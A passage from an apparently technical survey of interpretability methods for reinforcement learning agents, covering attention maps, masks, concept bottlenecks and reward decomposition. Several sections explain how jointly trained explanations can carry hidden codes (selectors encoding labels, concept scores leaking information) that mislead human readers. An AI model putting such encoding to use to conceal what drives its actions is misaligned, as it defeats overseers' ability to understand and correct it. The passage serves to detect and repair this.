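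A query can search by content, for example for enemies anywhere on the screen, and the position code in the answer gives their location. It can also search by position and return whatever is there. In Space Invaders, the agent kept two spots of attention on either side of its ship and moved away when a bullet crossed one. Mott and colleagues call these trip wires. They point out that perturbation maps can't reveal decisions based on something being absent from the frame.

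On 57 games, the attention agent's median score was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for an agent without attention and 45% for one with a recurrent memory but no attention. The medians exaggerate its lead over the second-best agent, since each scored higher than the other on 26 games and they tied on five. Both comparison agents also used a deeper image network, so the differences can't be attributed to the bottleneck alone. The results do show that an agent can act through a narrow bottleneck and remain competitive.

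Mott and colleagues also tested a version of the agent that kept the bottleneck and changed only the queries, which were fixed instead of depending on the agent's memory. Its median score over seven games was 275%, compared with 541% for the full agent. In Seaquest, however, the fixed-query version scored 1,436% and the full agent scored 28%.

In one of several checks on the attention maps, a fish was pasted into the Seaquest image when and where fish never appear. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired. The shot didn't remove the fish, which was only pixels, so the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that attention and behaviour both generalise to a new object. It doesn't show that the agent would have ignored the fish if its attention had been elsewhere. Testing that would require overwriting the attention map.

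They also computed perturbation saliency for the same agent. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, blurring the regions under one attention map mostly changed the action probabilities, while blurring those under another mostly changed the estimated value.

### Small weights and mixed features

An attention map can mislead even when the action depends on it, because a softmax gives each of the 540 locations some weight. If one location has the largest weight and each of the others has 5% as much, the map looks like a single bright spot, but 96% of the weight lies outside it.

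A single location that looks faint on the attention map can also determine the action. Suppose one location has a weight of 0.99 and another has a weight of 0.01, and one component of the value vector is always 0 at the first location and either 1 or −1 at the second. That component of the attention output is then 0.01 or −0.01, and the next layer can multiply it by 100, making it large enough to determine the action.

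Mott and colleagues tested whether the agent relies on the faint regions of its attention map. They set every weight below 10% of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the others and let the trained agent play. It kept 88% (±11) of its score in Breakout, 89% (±13) in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% (±12) in Space Invaders and 116% (±29) in Seaquest. They conclude that the agent mostly uses the bright regions. This is the right kind of test because it changes the map itself. However, the margins for Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man allow for a loss of a fifth of the score, and an agent can earn a similar score with different actions.

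Even with the cut-off, the features at a location don't come only from that location. With the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list, each grid location combines information from a 36 × 36 pixel square of a 210 × 160 frame. The recurrent layer can then pass information to neighbouring locations at every step, so it could carry something from one edge of the screen to the other within about 26 steps. A bright spot on the player's ship might therefore mean that the policy is using information about an enemy in the corner. The perturbation maps provide some reassurance, but Mott and colleagues blurred only the latest frame, after more than 200 unaltered ones, so their test could not detect anything that had moved across the grid earlier.

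### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers who study language models have argued at length about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In these networks, an encoder turns each word into a vector, an attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction from that average.

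If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients. The mean rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes with a recurrent encoder, in which each word's vector also depends on the words around it, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with an encoder that processes each word separately. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent encoder mixes information from different words. Mott and colleagues' agent also has a recurrent layer before its attention.

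Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models. For one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction essentially unchanged, and they could do the same for many other texts. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are decisive. In a related test, summarised in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weights to zero and often had to remove many before the prediction changed.

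In the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review in the data has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. They also argue that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

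Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to match the original predictions while moving their attention as far as possible from the original weights. On film reviews, such a model performed as well as the original with substantially different attention, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used both sets of weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. For diabetes, the scores were 0.753 and 0.503.

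This is good evidence that trained attention picks out words useful for the task, but weaker evidence that the original model relied on those words, because the simpler model is a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

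Later work hasn't settled whether attention explains a model's output. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that, even after this adversarial training, attention remains tied to how much information a word's vector carries about the output. But that vector may already contain information from other words. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu considered only tasks where attention agrees with feature importance, and their experiments with people still found it unsuitable for increasing trust in and reliance on a model.

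Jain and Wallace's interventions are hard to dismiss under Roy and colleagues' definition of causal faithfulness, because overwriting the attention weights often had almost no effect on the output. An explanation can therefore be part of the computation that produces the output and still not be causally faithful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed a simple check of whether a model gets worse when its attention weights are fixed to be equal. They argue that attention doesn't explain a model's predictions if the model doesn't need it. On one set of news articles, fixing the weights only lowered the score from 0.964 to 0.960.

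### Maps that cost nothing in score

An Atari experiment in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) comes close to this check, although its purpose was to build a saliency map into the agent without lowering the agent's score. The attention module sits between the convolutional layers of a standard Atari network and the layers that choose the action. It outputs a positive number for each location and multiplies the features there by that number. It doesn't use a softmax, and the main version doesn't sum over locations. If the module outputs the same number everywhere, the network is equivalent to the standard one.

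The main version is called Sparse. A second version, Dense, produces sharper maps. Nikulin and colleagues trained five agents of each kind per game, with these mean scores:

| Game | Standard network | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
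| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

Sparse performs about as well as the standard network. Its high score in Space Invaders has a standard deviation of 13,230. Dense gives clearer pictures but usually plays worse, partly because it sums over locations and so loses information about where things are.

The agent can evidently play as well without attention, which counts somewhat against the maps as explanations. The next layer can also undo the module's scaling by using larger weights for the dimmed locations, so the policy may still use a region that is dark on the map.

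Nikulin and colleagues compared the maps with eye-tracking records of people playing five of the games. They report that every model did better than random and that none was clearly best, but on one measure, where chance is 0.5, Sparse scored 0.453 in Seaquest and Dense scored 0.419 in Space Invaders. Agreement with human gaze measures only how plausible a map is, since an agent may play well by using parts of the screen that people never look at. The other maps tested came from two other networks with built-in attention, so the experiment doesn't show whether built-in maps are better than post-hoc ones.

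People also read strategies into built-in maps, as they do with post-hoc maps. When Dense's attention moved to a newly opened tunnel in Breakout, Nikulin and colleagues took this to suggest that the agent saw shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. Atrey and colleagues found that a very similar claim did not hold when they moved the tunnel.

### A mask in front of a finished policy

SSINet, a mask network by Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, looks like built-in attention in a diagram but is a post-hoc method. In its first stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy's feature extractor and action predictor together, with no mask. In the second stage, both are frozen and only a decoder learns. The decoder turns the policy's features into a mask $M(s)$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel,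 and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(M(s) \odot s) - \pi(s) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M(s) \rVert_1$$

over 50,000 recorded states, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is the action matching that Yang and colleagues criticise, and the second keeps the mask small.

Shi and colleagues tested the masks in Duckietown by letting the policy drive with masked images. On nine of ten maps, its return was higher than with the full images. They take this as a sign that the masks keep what is relevant to the task and remove what isn't. That may be true, but if the masks had hidden only things the policy ignored, the return should have stayed the same. The improvement suggests that the background affected the original policy's driving, so a mask that leaves it out is an incomplete explanation of that policy.

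Masks can also be compared by the returns of policies trained on only the pixels the masks keep. In Seaquest, these returns were 2,357 with SSINet's masks, 1,830 with perturbation maps and 836 with gradient maps. This comparison shows how much useful information the masks preserve, but not what the original policy used.

Multiplying by a mask also fails to register black objects, because a black pixel has the value 0 and stays 0 under any mask. Shi and colleagues therefore had to add a small value to every pixel in the game Tennis.

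### Training the map to agree with people

In *Learning to Explain*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted maps that identify the objects an agent is using, such as the ball or the opponent, instead of only highlighting pixels. Their method, Concept-PPO, trains the explanations and the policy together and uses human labels to shape the explanations. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

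The network divides the frame into patches, for example 336 patches of 10 × 10 pixels, and turns each into a vector. A pre-masking step compares the patches with one another and gives each a mask value $m_p$, which scales down the patches that don't matter to the decision. The remaining patches go to a concept query, which compares each patch $p$ with a learned vector for each concept $c$ and outputs a score $\alpha_{pc}$. Ji and colleagues call the whole design a spatial concept transformer. The scores are the explanation, and they also determine the action:

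$$\gamma_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \alpha_{pc}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \text{softmax}_a\Big(\sum_c \gamma_c\, \beta_{c,a}\Big)$$

Here $P$ is the number of patches, and $\beta_{c,a}$ measures how strongly concept $c$ favours action $a$. The $\beta$s are the same for every frame.

Labelling every frame by hand would be impractical, so people label a small set and a separate network, the attention guider, learns to imitate them. During reinforcement learning it supplies target values for each new frame. The full loss is

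$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \psi\Big(\lVert m - m_{\text{guide}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha - \alpha_{\text{guide}} \rVert^2\Big)$$

where the last term covers only the patches that the mask keeps, and $\psi$ and $\lambda$ set how much agreement with the labels counts.

After 5 million steps of training, Ji and colleagues played five test episodes per game. The ± figures are the spread they report.

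| Game | PPO | Concept-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 20.2 ± 0.8 |
| Seaquest | 438 ± 10 | 770 ± 18 |
| Space Invaders | 1,040 ± 24 | 1,232 ± 39 |
| Enduro | 218 ± 83 | 336 ± 90 |
| Assault | 2,852 ± 886 | 3,415 ± 1,167 |
| BattleZone | 17,000 ± 5,357 | 28,200 ± 5,004 |

The text gives an average improvement of 20% for the last five games, but the table implies about 47%. Concept-PPO has a different network and also receives information from people about where the important objects are, so the comparison can't show which raised the scores. Training was also short. Nikulin and colleagues trained their standard network for ten times as many steps, and it scored 3,808 in Enduro.

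In the user study, 30 people named the objects they considered important in three of the games, then watched videos of the explanations and said which objects each agent seemed to focus on. Ji and colleagues measured the overlap between the two sets, counting only objects that more than half the participants chose. Concept-PPO's overlap score was 1 in Pong, 1 in Space Invaders and 0.67 in BattleZone. On average, about 82% of participants agreed that it had labelled a given concept correctly. In each game, over 70% preferred its explanations to gradient maps, perturbation maps and Mott and colleagues' attention maps. They were asked to judge partly by how well a method linked regions to predefined concepts, which only Concept-PPO tries to do.

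These evaluations all measure plausibility, because Ji and colleagues trained the maps to match what people consider important and then asked people whether they matched. The overlap score can penalise a faithful explanation. In Pong, 68% of participants saw the perturbation map highlight the score display, but only 11% considered the display important, which lowered the method's overlap. Highlighting the display was still correct if blurring it changed the agent's output.

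As a separate argument for faithfulness, Ji and colleagues state that lowering $\gamma_c$, with the other weights unchanged, never brings the policy closer to the actions that concept $c$ favours. This concerns how the concept weights affect the action. It doesn't establish that the weight labelled "ball" measures the ball, which is the same problem as with the robot's number labelled "sensor 2".

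The concept labels in Pong may leave out information the agent uses. The formula for $\gamma_c$ averages over all patches, which discards their positions. If the scores matched the human labels exactly, the weight for the ball would be almost the same wherever the ball was, and the agent couldn't use it to choose between moving its paddle up or down. Yet the agent scored 20.2 out of a possible 21. If it works as the published equations describe, its concept scores must also encode position, perhaps through small differences in strength. A person looking at the map would see the ball correctly labelled but miss the position information that the agent uses to move the paddle.

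## How a jointly trained explanation can hide information

Joint training rewards the explanation module and the policy together for good actions. That reward doesn't require the policy to use the explanation as a person would read it, so a private code can form between the two, such as the one that may carry the ball's position in Concept-PPO.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) showed that such codes do form in classifiers that explain their outputs by selecting features.

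### The choice of features as a message

In the methods they study, a selector network keeps a few features of an input $x$, a mask hides the rest, and a predictor network guesses the label $y$ from what remains. The two networks learn together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\theta(y \mid m(x,s)) - \alpha R(s)\big], \qquad s \sim g_\phi(x)$$

Here $s$ records which features the selector keeps, $m(x,s)$ is the masked input, and $R(s)$ grows with the number of features kept. L2X and INVASE are popular methods of this kind. In a reinforcement learning agent, the policy would replace the predictor, and the return would replace the log-probability.

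The designer wants the selector to keep features whose values determine the label. But the selector receives the whole input, so it can compute the label itself and pass it on through its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues call this encoding. They count a selection $S$ as correct if

$$F(y \mid x_S) = F(y \mid x)$$

where $F$ is the true distribution and the left side uses only the values of the selected features. Under encoding, the predictor does better than $F(y \mid x_S)$ allows, because it also learns from which features are missing.

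Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding can be the best solution to the joint objective. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as possible labels, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature per input. Choosing one of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit can convey up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. L2X conveyed the label this way in practice, classifying digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image.

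A jointly trained explanation can also leave out features that determine which other features matter. In one example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. The selector can use the blood test to pick the scan or the X-ray and then leave out the test result, since the predictor can infer it from the choice. On three synthetic datasets with such a feature, L2X and INVASE selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, though it mattered in all of them. Similarly, a driving agent could look at different parts of the road depending on a traffic light but never highlight the light.

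### A worked example with ten bits

Suppose an agent sees ten fair random bits and should press a button exactly when their sum is odd. The selector reads all ten bits, then shows the policy only bit 1 if the sum is odd and only bit 2 if it is even. The policy learns to press the button whenever it sees bit 1. It is always right, and every explanation is a single bit.

The explanation is badly wrong, because the action depends on all ten bits. Bit 1 alone gives no information about the parity, since the other nine are equally likely to have an odd or an even sum:

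$$P(\text{odd} \mid x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The joint objective still favours this code over an honest explanation. If $R(s)$ counts the visible bits, the code scores $-\alpha$, because a certain and correct prediction has a log-probability of 0. Showing all ten bits scores $-10\alpha$. (Showing bit 1 for odd and nothing for even would be cheaper still, at $-\alpha/2$ on average.)

A separate evaluator can be trained on masks chosen independently of the bits. Given only bit 1, the parity is equally likely to be odd or even, so this evaluator can do no better than chance and scores 50% on the selector's explanations. The drop from 100% to 50% shows that the selector's choice of mask encoded the parity.

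An experimenter could also expose it by flipping the visible bit while holding the mask fixed, which would leave the action unchanged. But showing bit 2 instead of bit 1 would change the action, so the mask would pass a test that only checks whether changing the explanation changes the behaviour.

### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues train their evaluator, EVAL-X, in this way, showing it each feature with probability ½ regardless of the input. Which features are missing then gives no information about the input, and an ideal evaluator learns $F(y \mid x_S)$ for every possible selection. Retraining an ordinary predictor on the selector's masks wouldn't work, because the predictor could also learn the code.

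Their proposed fix, REAL-X, applies the same idea to the explanation method. The predictor learns only from random masks, while the selector learns to choose features that help this predictor. Both networks can learn at the same time, but the selector no longer influences the predictor, so they can't develop a shared code. As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation procedure but trains the predictor on the selector's masks. The table gives the accuracy of both methods on handwritten digits.

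| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The comparison with BASE-X suggests that the random masks account for most of REAL-X's advantage. REAL-X still loses 7 points, even though its predictor and EVAL-X were trained in the same way. Its selector may have relied on mistakes specific to its own predictor.

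They also asked two radiologists to rank the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This test is more informative than most studies of what people find convincing, because the radiologists had not learned the code and had to rely on the visible regions.

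Random masks make the predictor's task harder. In the ten-bit example, the predictor can learn the parity rule only when all ten bits are visible, which happens once in 1,024 examples. With 30 bits, it would happen about once in a billion. On the synthetic data, 3% to 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

EVAL-X has a related weakness. A random mask shows about 392 of the 784 pixels in a digit, so the evaluator almost never trains on selections as sparse as L2X's single pixel. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 predictors, each trained on a different subset of features, and found only small differences, but they used the synthetic data, which has just 11 features.

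Random masks also don't solve the problem of the two sensors that always agree. An explanation that shows only sensor 2 would score well under EVAL-X, because sensor 2's reading predicts every turn, even though the policy doesn't use it.

Jethani and colleagues experimented only on classifiers. Mott and colleagues' Atari agent could in principle also learn to encode information in where it attends, because each answer its attention returns includes the location's position as well as its content. One way to test this would be to train an evaluator on random attention maps.

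### Concept bottlenecks and the order of training

A concept bottleneck requires the network to predict named concepts before it predicts anything else. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as $\hat y = f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts the concepts $\hat c$ from the input and $f$ predicts the label from the concepts. They compare three ways of training it:

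- Independent training fits $g$ to human concept labels and fits $f$ to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the concept labels influence training. At 0 they have no effect, and as $\lambda$ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

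Koh and colleagues tested these models on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
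| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| No concepts | 0.441 | – | 0.175 | – |

They also trained post-hoc decoders to read the concepts out of the standard network. The decoders' errors were 0.680 for knees and 0.093 for birds, so training a network with the concepts made the concepts considerably easier to recover.

A person can also overwrite a predicted concept and see how the output changes. Correcting two concepts lowered the knee grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its $f$ had learned from true concepts. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when given the true concepts, evidently because its $f$ had learned to use the concept scores in a way that didn't match their names.

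### Leakage through concept scores

The concepts usually reach $f$ as scores or probabilities rather than yes or no answers, so their exact values can encode extra information. Suppose there is a wall ahead, and the agent should turn left half the time and right the other half, depending on something that no concept describes. A jointly trained network could give "wall ahead" a probability of 0.99 when the agent should turn left and 0.95 when it should turn right. A person would read both as "yes", and the concept's accuracy would be perfect.

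The concept loss does little to prevent this. The usual cross-entropy loss is only 0.041 higher for a score of 0.95 than for 0.99. Weighted by $\lambda = 0.01$, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the difference is 0.0004, while knowing which way to turn can lower the action loss by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores $\hat c$ carry about the answer beyond what the true yes-or-no concepts $c$ provide:

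$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

In the example, the uncertainty about the turn is one bit given the true concept and zero given the score, so the leakage is one bit.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) provides direct evidence that joint training causes leakage. It compares models that have only one concept in the bottleneck with a predictor that receives the concept's true value. The jointly trained models had much lower error than this predictor, so their concept scores must have contained information beyond the concept. Models trained independently or sequentially performed about as well as the predictor.

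Sequential training can still leak information by accident. In a synthetic demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a sequential model reached 95.9% accuracy using the scores of three concepts, where guessing would give about 60%. Some of this gain is legitimate, because the true concepts also help with the task. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes the leakage to the scores being a compressed version of the input that preserves some of its structure. A later layer can therefore find useful information in the scores even if the concept network hasn't learned a code to pass it on.

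Accurate concepts can therefore still leak information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes measuring leakage by training one classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones, then checking how much better the first performs. All this evidence comes from supervised models rather than reinforcement learning agents.

### Repairs for concept bottlenecks

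Hard concepts replace each score with a definite value, such as yes or no. In the wall example, 0.99 and 0.95 both become "yes", which removes the code. A network could still encode information in wrong concept values, but this would show up as concept error. However, $f$ can't distinguish a confident prediction from a borderline one, and joint training is more difficult because gradients don't pass through a threshold.

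When the concept network is trained separately, the loss on the final answer never changes it, so training doesn't reward it for encoding extra information. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes a drawback of independent training, which is that $f$ learns from true concepts but has to use predicted ones. Sequential training avoids this mismatch but leaves the accidental leakage. For birds, both methods had an error about 4 points higher than joint training. Raising $\lambda$ is a compromise. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) recommends a fairly high value for models with soft scores, but finds that some leakage is often unavoidable.

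A designer could also penalise information that gets around the explanation. When the concepts are incomplete, some models add a bypass that carries other information to the output. Koh and colleagues suggest an adversarial loss to stop the bypass from duplicating the concepts. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses a milder method called whitening, which removes correlations between the concepts and the bypass. But uncorrelated quantities can still share information. If $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, $c^2$ is uncorrelated with $c$, although $c$ determines it exactly. Zabounidis and colleagues also had to limit the whitening to keep training stable.

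For a mask, the equivalent would be a penalty on how well another network can predict the action from the hidden features. In the ten-bit example, this penalty does not detect the code if the other network learns from random masks, because any nine bits leave the parity equally likely to be odd or even. If the network learns from the selector's own masks, it can predict the parity from which bit is visible to the policy, so the penalty detects the code. In the two-sensor example, either sensor predicts the turn, so the penalty would force the mask to show both, including the one the policy ignores.

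### Concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning agents

Zabounidis and colleagues trained concept policy models jointly for a game of tag in which a team of robots defends a goal. The concepts include the opponents' positions, their strategy and whether one is close enough to tag. One version acts on the concepts alone. Another leaves out the position and orientation concepts but adds a bypass. The table gives the defenders' win rates and, in brackets, their win rates after the concepts are corrected.

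| Setting | No concepts | Concepts only | Fewer concepts and a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 0.19 | 0.83 (0.84) | 0.51 (0.55) |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 0.16 | 0.74 (0.80) | 0.55 (0.57) |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 0.31 | 0.78 (0.86) | 0.32 (0.40) |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.00) |

The concepts affect behaviour. Forcing the "in range" concept to 1 made the agents much more likely to tag, and correcting the concepts on real robots raised the win rate from 25% to 95%, though over only 20 episodes. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained a two-robot team on the smaller set of concepts without a bypass, it won 23% of its games, compared with 51% with the bypass. The bypass therefore gave the policy useful information that the concepts did not.

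The simulated results are also some evidence against heavy leakage. If the policy relied on extra information hidden in its concept scores, replacing those scores with true values should have lowered the win rate, but it rose slightly. However, Zabounidis and colleagues describe correcting concepts when the model got them wrong, so information hidden in the scores of correctly predicted concepts could have remained.

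*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a more direct check. In a cooking game, jointly trained agents earned about the same reward as agents whose concept network received no gradients from the reward. The thesis presents this as reassurance that the joint agents were not "hacking" their concept estimates. The test is weak, because the concepts alone may have been enough for the game, in which case hiding extra information in the estimates would not have raised the reward.

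*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) introduces SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), which avoid joint training. One component extracts objects from the screen, another computes relations between them, and a third chooses the action. Designers can optimise each component separately, so the reward doesn't have to shape the object detector. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) adds that the last component must also be readable, for example a decision tree, because a reader can understand the concepts without knowing how the agent combines them.

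Labeling concepts takes a lot of work in reinforcement learning, since an agent may visit millions of states. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels by alternating between training a concept network and training the policy. The current policy collects frames, and people or a program label the ones for which five concept networks' predictions differ most. The concept network learns from these labels and is then frozen while the policy learns to act on its output. For discrete concepts, the policy receives only the most probable value, so LICORICE combines hard concepts with separate training.

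Ye and colleagues compared it with a single-agent version of the jointly trained concept policy model, called CPM. Reward is expressed as a fraction of what an agent with the true concepts earned.

| Environment | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, CPM | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, CPM | Concept error, LICORICE | Concept error, CPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 4 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
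| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Separate training and hard concepts seem to have barely reduced reward in these games. The agents did worse when the labels came from GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model, instead of humans. They earned 83% of the maximum reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25% in the other three environments.

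With only 1,000 labels in Pong, LICORICE earned 99% of the maximum reward while 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these errors may be harmless, because each concept has at least 88 possible values and a prediction off by one counts as wrong. But the policy learned from the predicted values, so it could have adapted to consistent mistakes, such as a ball position always ten pixels too high. A person who read that position from the bottleneck would be misled, even though the agent was playing almost perfectly.

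## Splitting the value function while it is being learned

A concept bottleneck describes what the agent observes now, but people often want to know what the agent stood to gain from an action. Many agents choose by comparing estimates of exactly that. In Q-learning there is no separate policy network. The agent estimates $Q(s,a)$ for each available action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and then updates the estimate:

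$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is a step size. Using the agent's own estimate for the next state in this way is called bootstrapping. A person can't tell from a single number why one action is better than another, so several research groups have trained agents whose estimates come in readable parts.

### One value for each kind of reward

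In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) divide the reward into kinds, such as fuel costs and crash penalties, and learn a separate value function $Q_c$ for each kind $c$. The agent takes the action with the highest total, $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$.

Suppose a delivery robot can either cross an icy yard or go around it, and has learned these values:

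| Action | Delivery | Energy | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard | 10 | −1 | −6 | 3 |
| Go around | 8 | −4 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

The two routes have almost the same total, but going around loses 2 in delivery and 3 in energy and saves 5.5 in collisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this list of differences a reward difference explanation. When there are many kinds of reward, they shorten it to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages here add up to 5, so the saving in collisions is enough by itself.

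These parts have causal faithfulness by construction, because the agent adds them up to choose. If an experimenter changed the collision value for going around from −0.5 to −2, the total would fall to 2 and the robot would cross the yard. But the label "collisions" is accurate only if that part predicts the collisions the robot will actually have, and this depends on the update:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \eta\big[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

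Every part bootstraps from the same next action $a^+$, the one with the highest total value. In HRA, an earlier method that van Seijen and colleagues designed to speed up learning, each part bootstraps from its own best action, so the parts' values can be based on futures that can't happen together.

For example, suppose a room contains gold worth 10 and treasure worth 15, and the agent can either take one, which ends the game, or wait. With $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting is worth 9.9 in HRA's gold part and 14.85 in its treasure part. The total of 24.75 is more than the 15 for taking the treasure now, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. If both parts bootstrap from the same action, waiting is worth 0 in gold and 14.85 in treasure, so the agent takes the treasure immediately.

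Juozapaitis and colleagues saw almost this behaviour in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. An HRA agent standing directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall, because its gold part still included gold it could have fetched instead. They also considered a method that bootstraps from whatever action the agent takes next, including random exploratory actions. The parts learned this way describe the agent while it explores, but the finished agent doesn't explore.

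They proved that when the values are stored in a table, each part of their method converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they also measured the error in Cliffworld, which is small enough to compute each part's correct value for the agent's current policy. The average error fell to nearly zero with the shared next action and stayed large with HRA.

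HRA's gold part was a false forecast, but it correctly explained why the agent walked into the wall, because it changed which action the agent chose. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a decision while being wrong about the future, which makes the parts useful for finding errors. In Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their agent's choices depended almost entirely on bonuses the designers added to guide learning, such as one for being close to the landing pad. The reward of 100 for landing safely and the penalty of 100 for crashing hardly mattered. They also found that some of HRA's parts had large positive values even though they could only receive penalties, and traced this to the optimiser.

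Each part learns only from its own reward, so training doesn't encourage the parts to pass hidden information to one another, as it can in a jointly trained concept bottleneck. The split may also reduce performance only slightly. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested HRA in the Highway simulation and found that the agent learned about as well as it did without the split. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic methods, where the critic's parts can explain how training influenced the policy but no longer directly determine which action the agent chooses.

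### A map of expected future states

Reward decomposition shows how much of each reward an action should bring, but not which events should bring it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, split the value by future state instead. Alongside $Q$, their agent learns a table $H(s,a)$ with an entry for every state and action. Each entry estimates how often that state and action will occur after the agent takes $a$ in $s$, with later visits discounted. They call the table a belief map and update it whenever they update $Q(s,a)$:

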